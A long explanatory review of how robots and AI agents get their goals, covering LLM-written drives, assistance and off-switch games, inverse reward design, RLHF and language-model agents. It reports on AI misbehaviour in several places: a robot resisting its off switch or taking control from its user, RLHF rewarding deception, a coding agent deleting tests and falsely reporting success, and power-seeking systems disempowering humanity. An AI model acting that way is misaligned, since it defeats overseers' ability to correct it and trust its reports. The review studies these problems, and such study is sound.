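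This is a sensible trade for a user who only cares about blue objects. But the evidence is thin, with three training runs per condition (nine for LEXA). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the purpose, because LEXA received no reward for lifting anything. Comparison with a robot rewarded for lifting any of the three cubes would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right one.

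The user's words also determined only which object the rewards applied to, since the researchers had already decided to reward approaching and lifting. If a user had said "learn to work without touching the blue cube", the language model might well have listed the blue cube as relevant, and the robot would then have learned to pick it up.

### How e-MDB acts on its drives

Another part of the group has developed e-MDB (the epistemic Multilevel Darwinist Brain), a cognitive architecture for robots that keep learning throughout their working lives. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. As in Psi, the robot learns its goals by discovering which states reduce its drives. It then learns a skill for reaching each goal again.

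A stored skill becomes active when the robot recognizes the domain it is in, the goal is active, and the skill has worked before from the present situation. The architecture multiplies these three activations, so a skill stays inactive if any of them is missing. The most active skill determines what the robot does.

Long tasks need intermediate steps. In one experiment, a robot had to put fruit on a scale, then drop it into one basket if it was good and another if it was bad. In the final stage, the robot received a reward for the task only when it had classified a fruit correctly. It found the steps in two ways:

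- Once it knew which situations let it classify a fruit, it made reaching those situations a sub-goal, and worked backwards from there.
- It compared those situations with goals it had learned earlier. It had already learned to activate the scale, and noticed that this led to the situations it needed.

The robot passes activation from the final goal down to the sub-goals and reduces it along the way, so a sub-goal is always less active than the final goal. The robot skips steps when it can.

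Fallas Hernández and colleagues ran each version ten times in a simulator. The robot that used both methods eventually needed about 5 actions per fruit, compared with 4 for one rewarded for every correct step and 11 for one that only worked backwards. This suggests that a robot rewarded only at the end can do nearly as well as one rewarded at each step. However, the robot had already practiced in earlier phases, including one that rewarded it for putting fruit in the middle of the table.

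### From a request to a drive function

The researchers wrote the drives themselves in the fruit experiment, whereas Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) have language models write them from a user's request in *From Language to Drives*. They chose this over letting a language model control the robot directly because they wanted to keep motivations that people can read and regulate.

The system has three stages. The first model receives the request, with or without a description of an image, and asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood the request. A built-in need for alignment motivates the robot to keep asking. The second model splits the agreed purpose into missions, each with a weight. The third writes a drive function for each mission. This function should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rise smoothly as the situation gets further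 from fulfilling it. The robot then uses e-MDB to reduce these drives.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the first stage on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each task, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They tried the requests under four conditions, with or without an image of the desired result and with or without dialogue.

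They measured success by the cosine similarity between the system's final description and one they had written themselves. This score is 1 when a language model represents two texts as having the same meaning and 0 when it represents them as unrelated. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, images improved the scores for the apples and the baskets by a statistically significant amount, but the descriptions still differed from the reference. With dialogue, scores were high and stable on all three tasks, with or without an image. Images mainly shortened the dialogue, which took an average of 3 rounds with them and 4.5 without. Some text-only conversations took as many as 11.

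Dialogue clearly helps, but the similarity measure could miss important errors. "Put the red apple on the right" and "put the red apple on the left" differ by only one word and would probably score high, even though a robot following one would fail at the other.

An expert then checked the missions and drives by hand. Dialogue led to significantly more valid missions. The drives for sorting cylinders into baskets were nearly all good, but those for stacking were invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity left over from the first stage, because the system did much better when given their own full description of the stacking task.

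A 40% failure rate would be too high for a household robot. The user would also have trouble noticing the failures, because they approve a paragraph in ordinary language while the robot acts on formulas they never have to see.

Finally, the researchers tested the whole system on a task where the robot had to place a red cylinder in a box, pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded in 3 or 4 steps, close to the minimum. It also settled on the right sequence of actions quickly, and acted more directly than they would expect from a robot exploring for novelty. This shows that drives written by a language model can guide a robot's learning. But the task was fairly simple, and the researchers counted the steps up to success, so the count doesn't show what the drives would lead the robot to do next.

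### What the apple drives reward

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues list the missions and drives that the system produced from their full description of the apple task. Here, x is the position from left to right, with 0.5 at the middle of the table, and y is the position from front to back. The gripper variable is 1 when the robot is holding something and 0 otherwise.

- Red apple in hand (weight 0.2): |gripper − 1| + |x_hand − x_red| + |y_hand − y_red|
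- Red apple on the right (weight 0.4): max(0, 0.5 − x_red)
- Green apple in hand (weight 0.6): |gripper − 1| + |x_hand − x_green| + |y_hand − y_green|
- Green apple on the left (weight 0.8): max(0, x_green − 0.5)

They don't calculate any values, so the positions, totals and criticisms that follow are not theirs. Suppose the red apple starts at (0.3, 0.4), the green one at (0.8, 0.4) and the empty hand at (0.5, 0.2). The robot moves the red apple to (0.7, 0.4) and then the green one to (0.2, 0.4).

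| Situation | Red in hand | Red on right | Green in hand | Green on left | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Both apples in place, hand still gripping the green one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both apples in place, hand open | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One apple held directly above the other at x = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting go of the green apple finishes the job but raises the total from 0.10 to 0.90, so a robot that minimized this total would never let go. The robot has to hold an apple to move it, but these drives also reward holding it for its own sake.

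The bottom row is worse, because the best possible outcome under its formulas is one in which neither apple is sorted. All four drives can be zero only if the hand and both apples share the same x and y, with x at exactly 0.5. The robot can achieve this by holding one apple over the other in the middle of the table, because the gripper variable doesn't specify what the robot is holding and none of the formulas include height. The printed formulas simplify Python code that may contain further conditions, but Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues describe them as working correctly.

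The placing drives can also fall to zero when an apple is no longer on the table. If the red apple rolls off the right-hand edge and ends up at x = 1.2, its drive is max(0, 0.5 − 1.2) = 0, so the mission counts as fulfilled. The original description specified the right side of the table, but the formula only measures whether the apple is far enough to the right. If the edge is at x = 1, the designer could use max(0, 0.5 − x, x − 1), which would give 0.2 for the fallen apple. Another term would be needed to detect an apple that rolled off the front.

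Another problem is that the weights are supposed to express how important each mission is, but the language model is also instructed to increase them from one step to the next to show the intended order. As a result, a misplaced green apple counts twice as much as a misplaced red one, just because the description mentioned the red one first.

e-MDB may avoid the worst of this. It doesn't simply minimize the weighted total, and a skill for placing an apple would normally include letting go. But after the robot had put both apples down, the only active drives from this request would be the ones for holding them, so it could start picking up apples it had already sorted. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues describe no rule for dropping a grasping mission once its apple is in place.

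The architecture already has a better way to handle steps. If the robot had discovered grasping as a sub-goal of placing, grasping would get its activation from the placing goal and should lose it once the apple was in place. The language model bypasses this mechanism by making grasping a mission with its own drive. The paper even gives an object in the robot's hand as its example of a "meaningful end-state" for a mission.

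One solution is for the language model to write drives only for the final arrangement, leaving e-MDB to find the steps. The fruit experiment suggests that this would reduce performance only slightly once the robot had learned the task, though learning it might take longer. If learning is too slow, the designer could switch off each grasping drive when its apple reaches the correct side. The total would then be zero with both apples in place, whether the hand was open or still gripping the green apple, so the designer would need another drive for an empty hand at the end.

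### When repeated runs disagree

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that when a purpose was well specified, the system produced essentially the same valid drives each time they ran it. When the purpose was ambiguous, repeated runs often produced different drives, some of them invalid. They suggest using this variation as a sign that the robot should ask the user more questions.

This seems like a good idea, because a false alarm only means the user has to answer an extra question. The robot could also use the differences to decide what to ask. If it stacks the cylinders in the middle of the table in one run and wherever the largest one already is in another, it can ask where the stack should go.

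To do this, the robot would have to compare what the drives reward, because two different formulas can reward the same thing. For example, |x − 0.7| and (x − 0.7)² are both zero only when x is 0.7. The robot could calculate each set of drives for a few hundred possible arrangements and check whether the same arrangements fulfil the request under every set. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues haven't tested their suggestion, so nobody knows how often it would catch a bad set of drives.

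Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the drives are right. A language model may resolve an ambiguity the same way every time because it chooses what most people would mean, even if this user means something else. If asked to put the apples where they belong, it might choose the fruit bowl in every run when the user wanted them arranged by colour. It can also make the same omission every time. For example, the apple drives count an apple on the floor as correctly placed, even though they came from a fully specified purpose, the kind that produces consistent results.

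## Assistance games, in which the agent infers its criterion from people

In an assistance game, the agent's criterion is whatever the person wants, and the agent keeps revising its estimate of what that is. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' robot, by contrast, pursues the drives written from a user's request, even if those drives are wrong.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game formally. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the same reward

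R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these by watching what the human does.

Assistance games are also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for the person.

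Because the reward is shared, the human also has a reason to teach. In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human's choices work out as follows:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
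| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person working alone would make two staples. When the robot is watching, the person does better to give up 0.02 of value and show that the two kinds of item are worth about the same.

This works only if the robot interprets the gesture correctly. What the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. The best pair of strategies requires the human and robot to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

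Finding good strategies also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions.

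### The off-switch game

An agent that scores its plans with its current cost function has a reason to stop an engineer from correcting that function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can remove this reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and being switched off is worth 0.

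Suppose the cleaning robot finds a pile of old papers and estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish. If they are, throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise the owner needs them, and throwing them away is worth −20. Throwing them away immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, and the owner always decides correctly, the papers are thrown away only if they are rubbish, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

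Real owners make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below a third. The same calculation for a more confident robot gives:

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time | Robot waits if the owner's error rate is below |
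|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision carries information about U. Lightning would switch the robot off regardless of what it was about to do, so the robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to it.

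They also give a formula for a human who makes mistakes, assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human allows the action and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision depends strongly on U. The second is what being overruled would cost if it happened at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is an extreme case, since it knows what it should do and its passenger doesn't. It shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

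Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the bell curve and the model of human error are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider humans with limited rationality and conclude that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. Uncertainty isn't enough, though, since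 the robot that is 95% confident still has doubts but won't wait for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence about the intended one. The robot has this evidence even when it can't consult the designer. The written reward differs from the intended one because the designer can't think of everything, whereas Singh and colleagues had studied rewards that differ from the designer's objective because the agent is limited.

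In the main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. One version of her reward gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, which are the only things on her training map. The robot is then used on a map where 5% of the ground is lava. If it follows the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training. If w̃ is the written reward and w* the intended one, then

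P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[intended reward earned in training by a robot that follows w̃])

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to w*. Alice's training map had no lava, so she would have written the same reward whether she valued lava at −100, 0 or 100. Her reward tells the robot about grass and dirt but nothing about lava.

The robot can read the vase penalty in the same way. Any penalty above 4 minutes would have passed the designer's test, so the robot can infer from a penalty of 5 only that the vase is worth more than 4 minutes. It therefore could not determine whether to take the shortcut in a hall where the vase usually survives.

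Uncertainty about the reward doesn't make the robot careful if it can't learn more. If it assigns equal probability to lava being worth −100, 0 or 100, the average is 0, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions and choose the route whose worst-case reward across the samples is highest.

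In simulation, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of the ground. Results were worse when Alice wrote her reward in terms of a classifier's labels, because the classifier labelled some lava as the target.

In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of ground in training, but lava registered as the target on only one of them. The written reward didn't show which sensor Alice cared about, so the robot went to the target that registered on both.

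This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are beneficial, such as a pot of gold. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be important. The method also depends on the robot's candidate rewards including the intended one, or something close to it.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

To infer what someone wants, a robot needs a model of how their wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't get this model from behaviour alone. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot observes the behaviour π = p(R) and has to work out R.

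Suppose Ben sets his alarm for 6 every night so that he can go running, then turns it off every morning and sleeps until 8. His friends would say that he wants to run but gives in to tiredness. But three other explanations fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Ben's planner | Ben's reward | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | R, which is 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else | He wants to set alarms and ignore them |
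| Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | −R | He wants to do anything except what he does |
| Acts this way whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |

The rational planner picks the action with the highest R, which is what Ben does. The anti-rational planner picks the same action because it has the lowest −R. The last planner ignores the reward. A helpful robot would put the alarm on the other side of the room if Ben's friends are right, but leave it by the bed if he is perfectly rational.

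Watching Ben for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the robot already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answers are also behaviour, and a planner that ignores rewards can still produce the sentence "I want to go running". A robot that asks its user questions therefore has to assume that people's answers usually reflect what they want.

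Without assumptions about Ben's planner, the robot could do a lot of harm. Whatever it does, he might have a reward for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible robot would.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for Ben's behaviour is 1,000 lines long. Any correct explanation can be used to compute his behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than that. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of the program for his behaviour plus a few extra lines, so it might take 1,005 lines.

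His friends' explanation also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which might bring it to 1,300 lines. A robot that prefers short programs will therefore choose one of the strange explanations. It also can't distinguish the friends' explanation from one in which the planner and the reward both have the opposite sign, because reversing two signs adds almost no code.

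Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible one is longer. Biases are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their own after hearing an argument. Their argument is fairly convincing, because a record of Ben's lie-ins doesn't include the judgement that they are mistakes. Simplicity still doesn't favour the sensible explanation when the program's running time is taken into account.

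The robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and their errors are random. Ben's errors aren't random, so a robot that assumed this would become very confident that he prefers to stay in bed. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. That could work for Ben, but only if the researchers included his bias in their model.

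Looking inside the person's planner might also help. In a poker example, Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair. She matches his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but a planner that calculated the odds from the cards would look different from one that studied Bob. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each variable in the planner stood for, which is much harder with a brain.

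People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share the assumptions behind these judgments, and hope researchers can find a small set that is enough for a machine to make them too.

### How much of a reward can be identified

Researchers already knew of two milder limits on inferring rewards. First, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but this is harmless. Second, behaviour in a single environment may reveal very little. For example, someone who drinks tea in a house without coffee hasn't shown which they prefer. If the person acts optimally, a robot can overcome this second limit by observing them in enough different environments.

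*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) extends this line of work to a learner that acts together with the person, and reports a proof that ideal environments for learning the reward exist. This is encouraging for assistance games, where the robot can influence which situations come up. But it can't overturn the earlier result, since every reward fits the person's behaviour unless the robot assumes something about how the person plans. It is still not known how weak that assumption can be, or how badly the robot goes wrong if the assumption is slightly false.

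### When the robot stops deferring

In the table for the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, it ignores an owner who is wrong more than 2% of the time. Critics object that the robot will therefore stop deferring once it has learned all it can, which they call the problem of fully updated deference.

One reply is that a robot with well-founded confidence doesn't need much supervision. If it is right about 99 piles of paper in 100, the owner loses little by letting it work unsupervised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew a person's values perfectly could lack facts that the person has, such as that the papers are for a tax return due tomorrow. But this reason to wait for the owner weakens as the robot comes to know more than the owner does, which is the situation that worries people about very capable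 AI.

A wrong starting belief is more dangerous. Suppose the robot is certain from the start that the papers are rubbish, when they are the owner's tax records. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so if the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot concludes that the owner is making a mistake. It acts at once, expecting to gain 10, and does 20 points of damage. A similar thing can happen if the right reward isn't among the robot's candidates. The robot will explain the owner's protests with whichever candidate fits them best, and may become very sure of it.

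Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Designers can also give some probability to every reward function they can think of. The original game keeps the person's reward parameters, θ, fixed, but designers can let what the person wants change over time, so that the robot never finishes learning about it.

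These measures help with uncertainty that designers anticipate. But people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake they didn't anticipate, and such a mistake can remove the robot's reason to leave the switch alone. The objection therefore seems to be a sound argument against relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the possibility that a robot would best serve an irrational person's preferences by taking control away from that person.

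### Reward modelling

Reward modelling is the most widely used relative of these ideas. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set it out as a research direction in 2018. Developers train a model to predict people's judgements of an agent's behaviour, then train the agent by reinforcement learning to score well on that model. When the judgements are comparisons, the usual assumption is

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

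where r is the score the model gives. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. This is noisy rationality again, so the method has a normative assumption built in. For behaviour that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues proposed training other agents in the same way to help with the evaluation.

The approach developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard stage in training AI assistants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF rewards deception, because the people who rate responses can be fooled, and that an assistant trained to produce a single highly rated response has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants, so asking a question can increase the reward.

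### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A player builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid from a plan that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most of its early attempts at building were wrong, so it learned mainly that building loses points and ended up doing almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed was one of the changes that helped a little. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

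AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search method adapted from AlphaZero then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The goal predictor is in effect the motivation component, but it gives the search method probabilities for possible goals instead of one fixed goal.

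In tests on new houses, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players, the averages were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with all the changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The choice of simulated human matters, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Assistants trained with models that combined imitation and planning performed best.

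With one of these models, the human needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. The human still needed 240 with an assistant trained to predict the player's next move, much like autocomplete, and 241 with one trained further to imitate an expert human assistant.

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones.

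This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. It doesn't show that they are better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test because it is hard to judge which of two single actions is better, such as a step left or a step up. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the agent starts with a wrong belief.

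The researchers could also compute the reward exactly during training, because they had the plan of each house. For a chatbot, they suggest having a language model judge whether the user's task is complete. They expect this to reduce deception, because the judge would have the task description and would be as capable as the chatbot. But the judge's verdict would then be the criterion, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

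### Deciding whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to agents built on language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question. This is the same comparison as in the off-switch game, with a penalty added for waiting.

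On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a strategy of always asking. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often chose to act first. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when a question would help, and they asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

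Another language model simulated the users in these tests, so real people may be harder to predict. REVOIR also relies on a language model to judge which intentions fit a request and how well an action would satisfy them. That model may be a practical source of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people use, since language models learn from much writing in which people explain what others want and where they went wrong. But the agent also inherits the model's mistakes about people, and a user's answer can correct only the mistakes the agent asks about.

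## Language-model agents, whose goals are written in words

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR uses a language model to estimate how well an action would satisfy a user. In a language-model agent, a language model also generates the action. A program sends the model a description of the situation, the model outputs the next action, and the program carries it out and reports the result. The user states the goal in an ordinary sentence, so nobody has to assign a numeric value to a vase or write a formula for where an apple belongs.

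A goal written as a sentence can still leave a lot out. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) imagines a coding agent whose only instruction is to clean up a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its developers can no longer use the tests to find out when something breaks. This failure is much like the cleaning robot breaking the vase, except that the coding agent has no numerical penalty that could be raised from 3 to 5.

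### Where the criteria are

A language-model agent gets its criteria from several places. For the coding agent they might be:

| Source | Example | Where it is when the agent acts | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt, from the user | "Clean up the repository" | In the text the model reads | Edit the text |
| System prompt, the standing instructions for a product | "Ask before deleting a file" | In the text the model reads | Edit the text |
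| Written specification, which the model's developer uses in training | Prefer actions that people can undo | Mainly in the model's weights | Edit the document, then retrain |
| Dispositions left by training | A habit of reporting success | In the model's weights | Retrain, with no text to edit |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any text.

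If the agent deletes the tests, the fault could lie in any of these places. Perhaps the user should have mentioned the tests, or the system prompt should have required permission. Perhaps training failed to teach the caution that the specification calls for, or it rewarded reports that sounded successful. An engineer can check both prompts by reading them, but finding a habit learned in training takes experiments.

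### One model that proposes, evaluates and selects

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes early language-model agents in terms borrowed from older cognitive architectures. In its framework, CoALA, working memory holds the agent's active goals, and long-term memories store experiences, facts and procedures. The agent decides what to do by proposing one or more actions, evaluating them and selecting one.

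CoALA has no separate motivation component. Its evaluation step comes closest, and can use fixed rules, learned values or the language model's own reasoning. Many agents of the time skipped this step. ReAct, for example, wrote some reasoning and an action, then carried out the action without comparing it with alternatives. In Tree of Thoughts, the same language model proposed and rated steps towards solving a puzzle. Voyager, which played Minecraft, used its model to choose an objective whenever it had none and to judge whether it had achieved that objective.

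SayCan, a kitchen robot with 551 fixed skills, evaluated each skill by combining a language model's estimate of how useful it would be with a learned estimate of whether it would work in the present situation. The evaluator was therefore only partly separate from the language model, which still determined what was worth doing.

Newer agents have more machinery around the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, calls this machinery a harness and says it supplies objectives, checks, retries and stopping rules. Some harnesses test the agent's work independently, so the agent can't certify its own success. This puts part of the criterion for success back into code that people can read. But if the harness accepts any repository whose tests all pass, the agent can meet the criterion by deleting a failing test.

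Keeping the goals in their own module doesn't fully separate motivation from the language model either. In *Unified Mind Model*, the Driver System manages the goals, and a monitor sends it updates on the task's progress. But the Driver System sends its signals to the language model as text, so the language model still interprets them when planning.

### What this costs in inspection and control

An engineer could find the reason MADbot's rover interrupted a drive to recharge by looking at two numbers. With the coding agent, an engineer can read the goal and the plan, but not the standard by which the agent preferred deleting the tests to repairing them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* presents this as a trade-off. People can read an agent's code, but it breaks easily in situations its designer didn't foresee. Language models handle new situations much better, but their weights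 are hard to interpret.

Using one model for every step also makes its mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the model misunderstands 10% of tasks and produces a bad plan for each of them. An independent evaluator that misses 10% of bad plans would let the agent carry out a bad plan in 1% of tasks. If the model evaluates its own plans with the same misunderstanding, the figure could be close to 10%.

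A designer can easily change the goal in the prompt, but can't replace the criterion separately from the planner and the world model, because all three depend on the same weights. For example, if the model deletes things too readily, retraining it to be more careful may also change its world model and how it plans.

Some agents can modify themselves too. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* warns that an agent that rewrites its own procedures could subvert its designers' intentions, and recommends giving a shopping assistant read-only access to its code. In 2023 it reported that no known language agent learned new procedures for making decisions. By 2026, Shkolnikov could cite a growing family of systems that rewrite their own machinery to raise their benchmark scores. Somebody has to choose the benchmark score, so these systems bring back the problem of writing a good reward.

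### The argument for goals in plain language

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language-model agents are much easier to align than earlier kinds of agents.

A language agent's goals are sentences, which its program stores in a file and gives to the model when the agent plans. In Smallville, a simulated town, each resident has a written life story, a record of memories and a daily plan. One resident wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours to vote for him. The stored sentences work like his beliefs and desires.

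The next premise is that stating a goal in a sentence avoids misspecification. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent learned to turn the red brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model encodes enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from turning it over.

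They also claim that a sentence keeps its meaning in new situations, which would prevent goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent trained in a game with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys when there were more than it could use. A language agent whose goal was to open chests would have no reason to collect spare keys. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because nothing in its training had distinguished colour from shape. A user can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

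The last premise is that people can read the agent's goals and plans, so they can stop a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it. A less capable AI might check the goals and plans automatically.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the effect on the risk of catastrophe with an earlier estimate by Carlsmith, which assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reduce three of his four probabilities, first by a lot and then by less:

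| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
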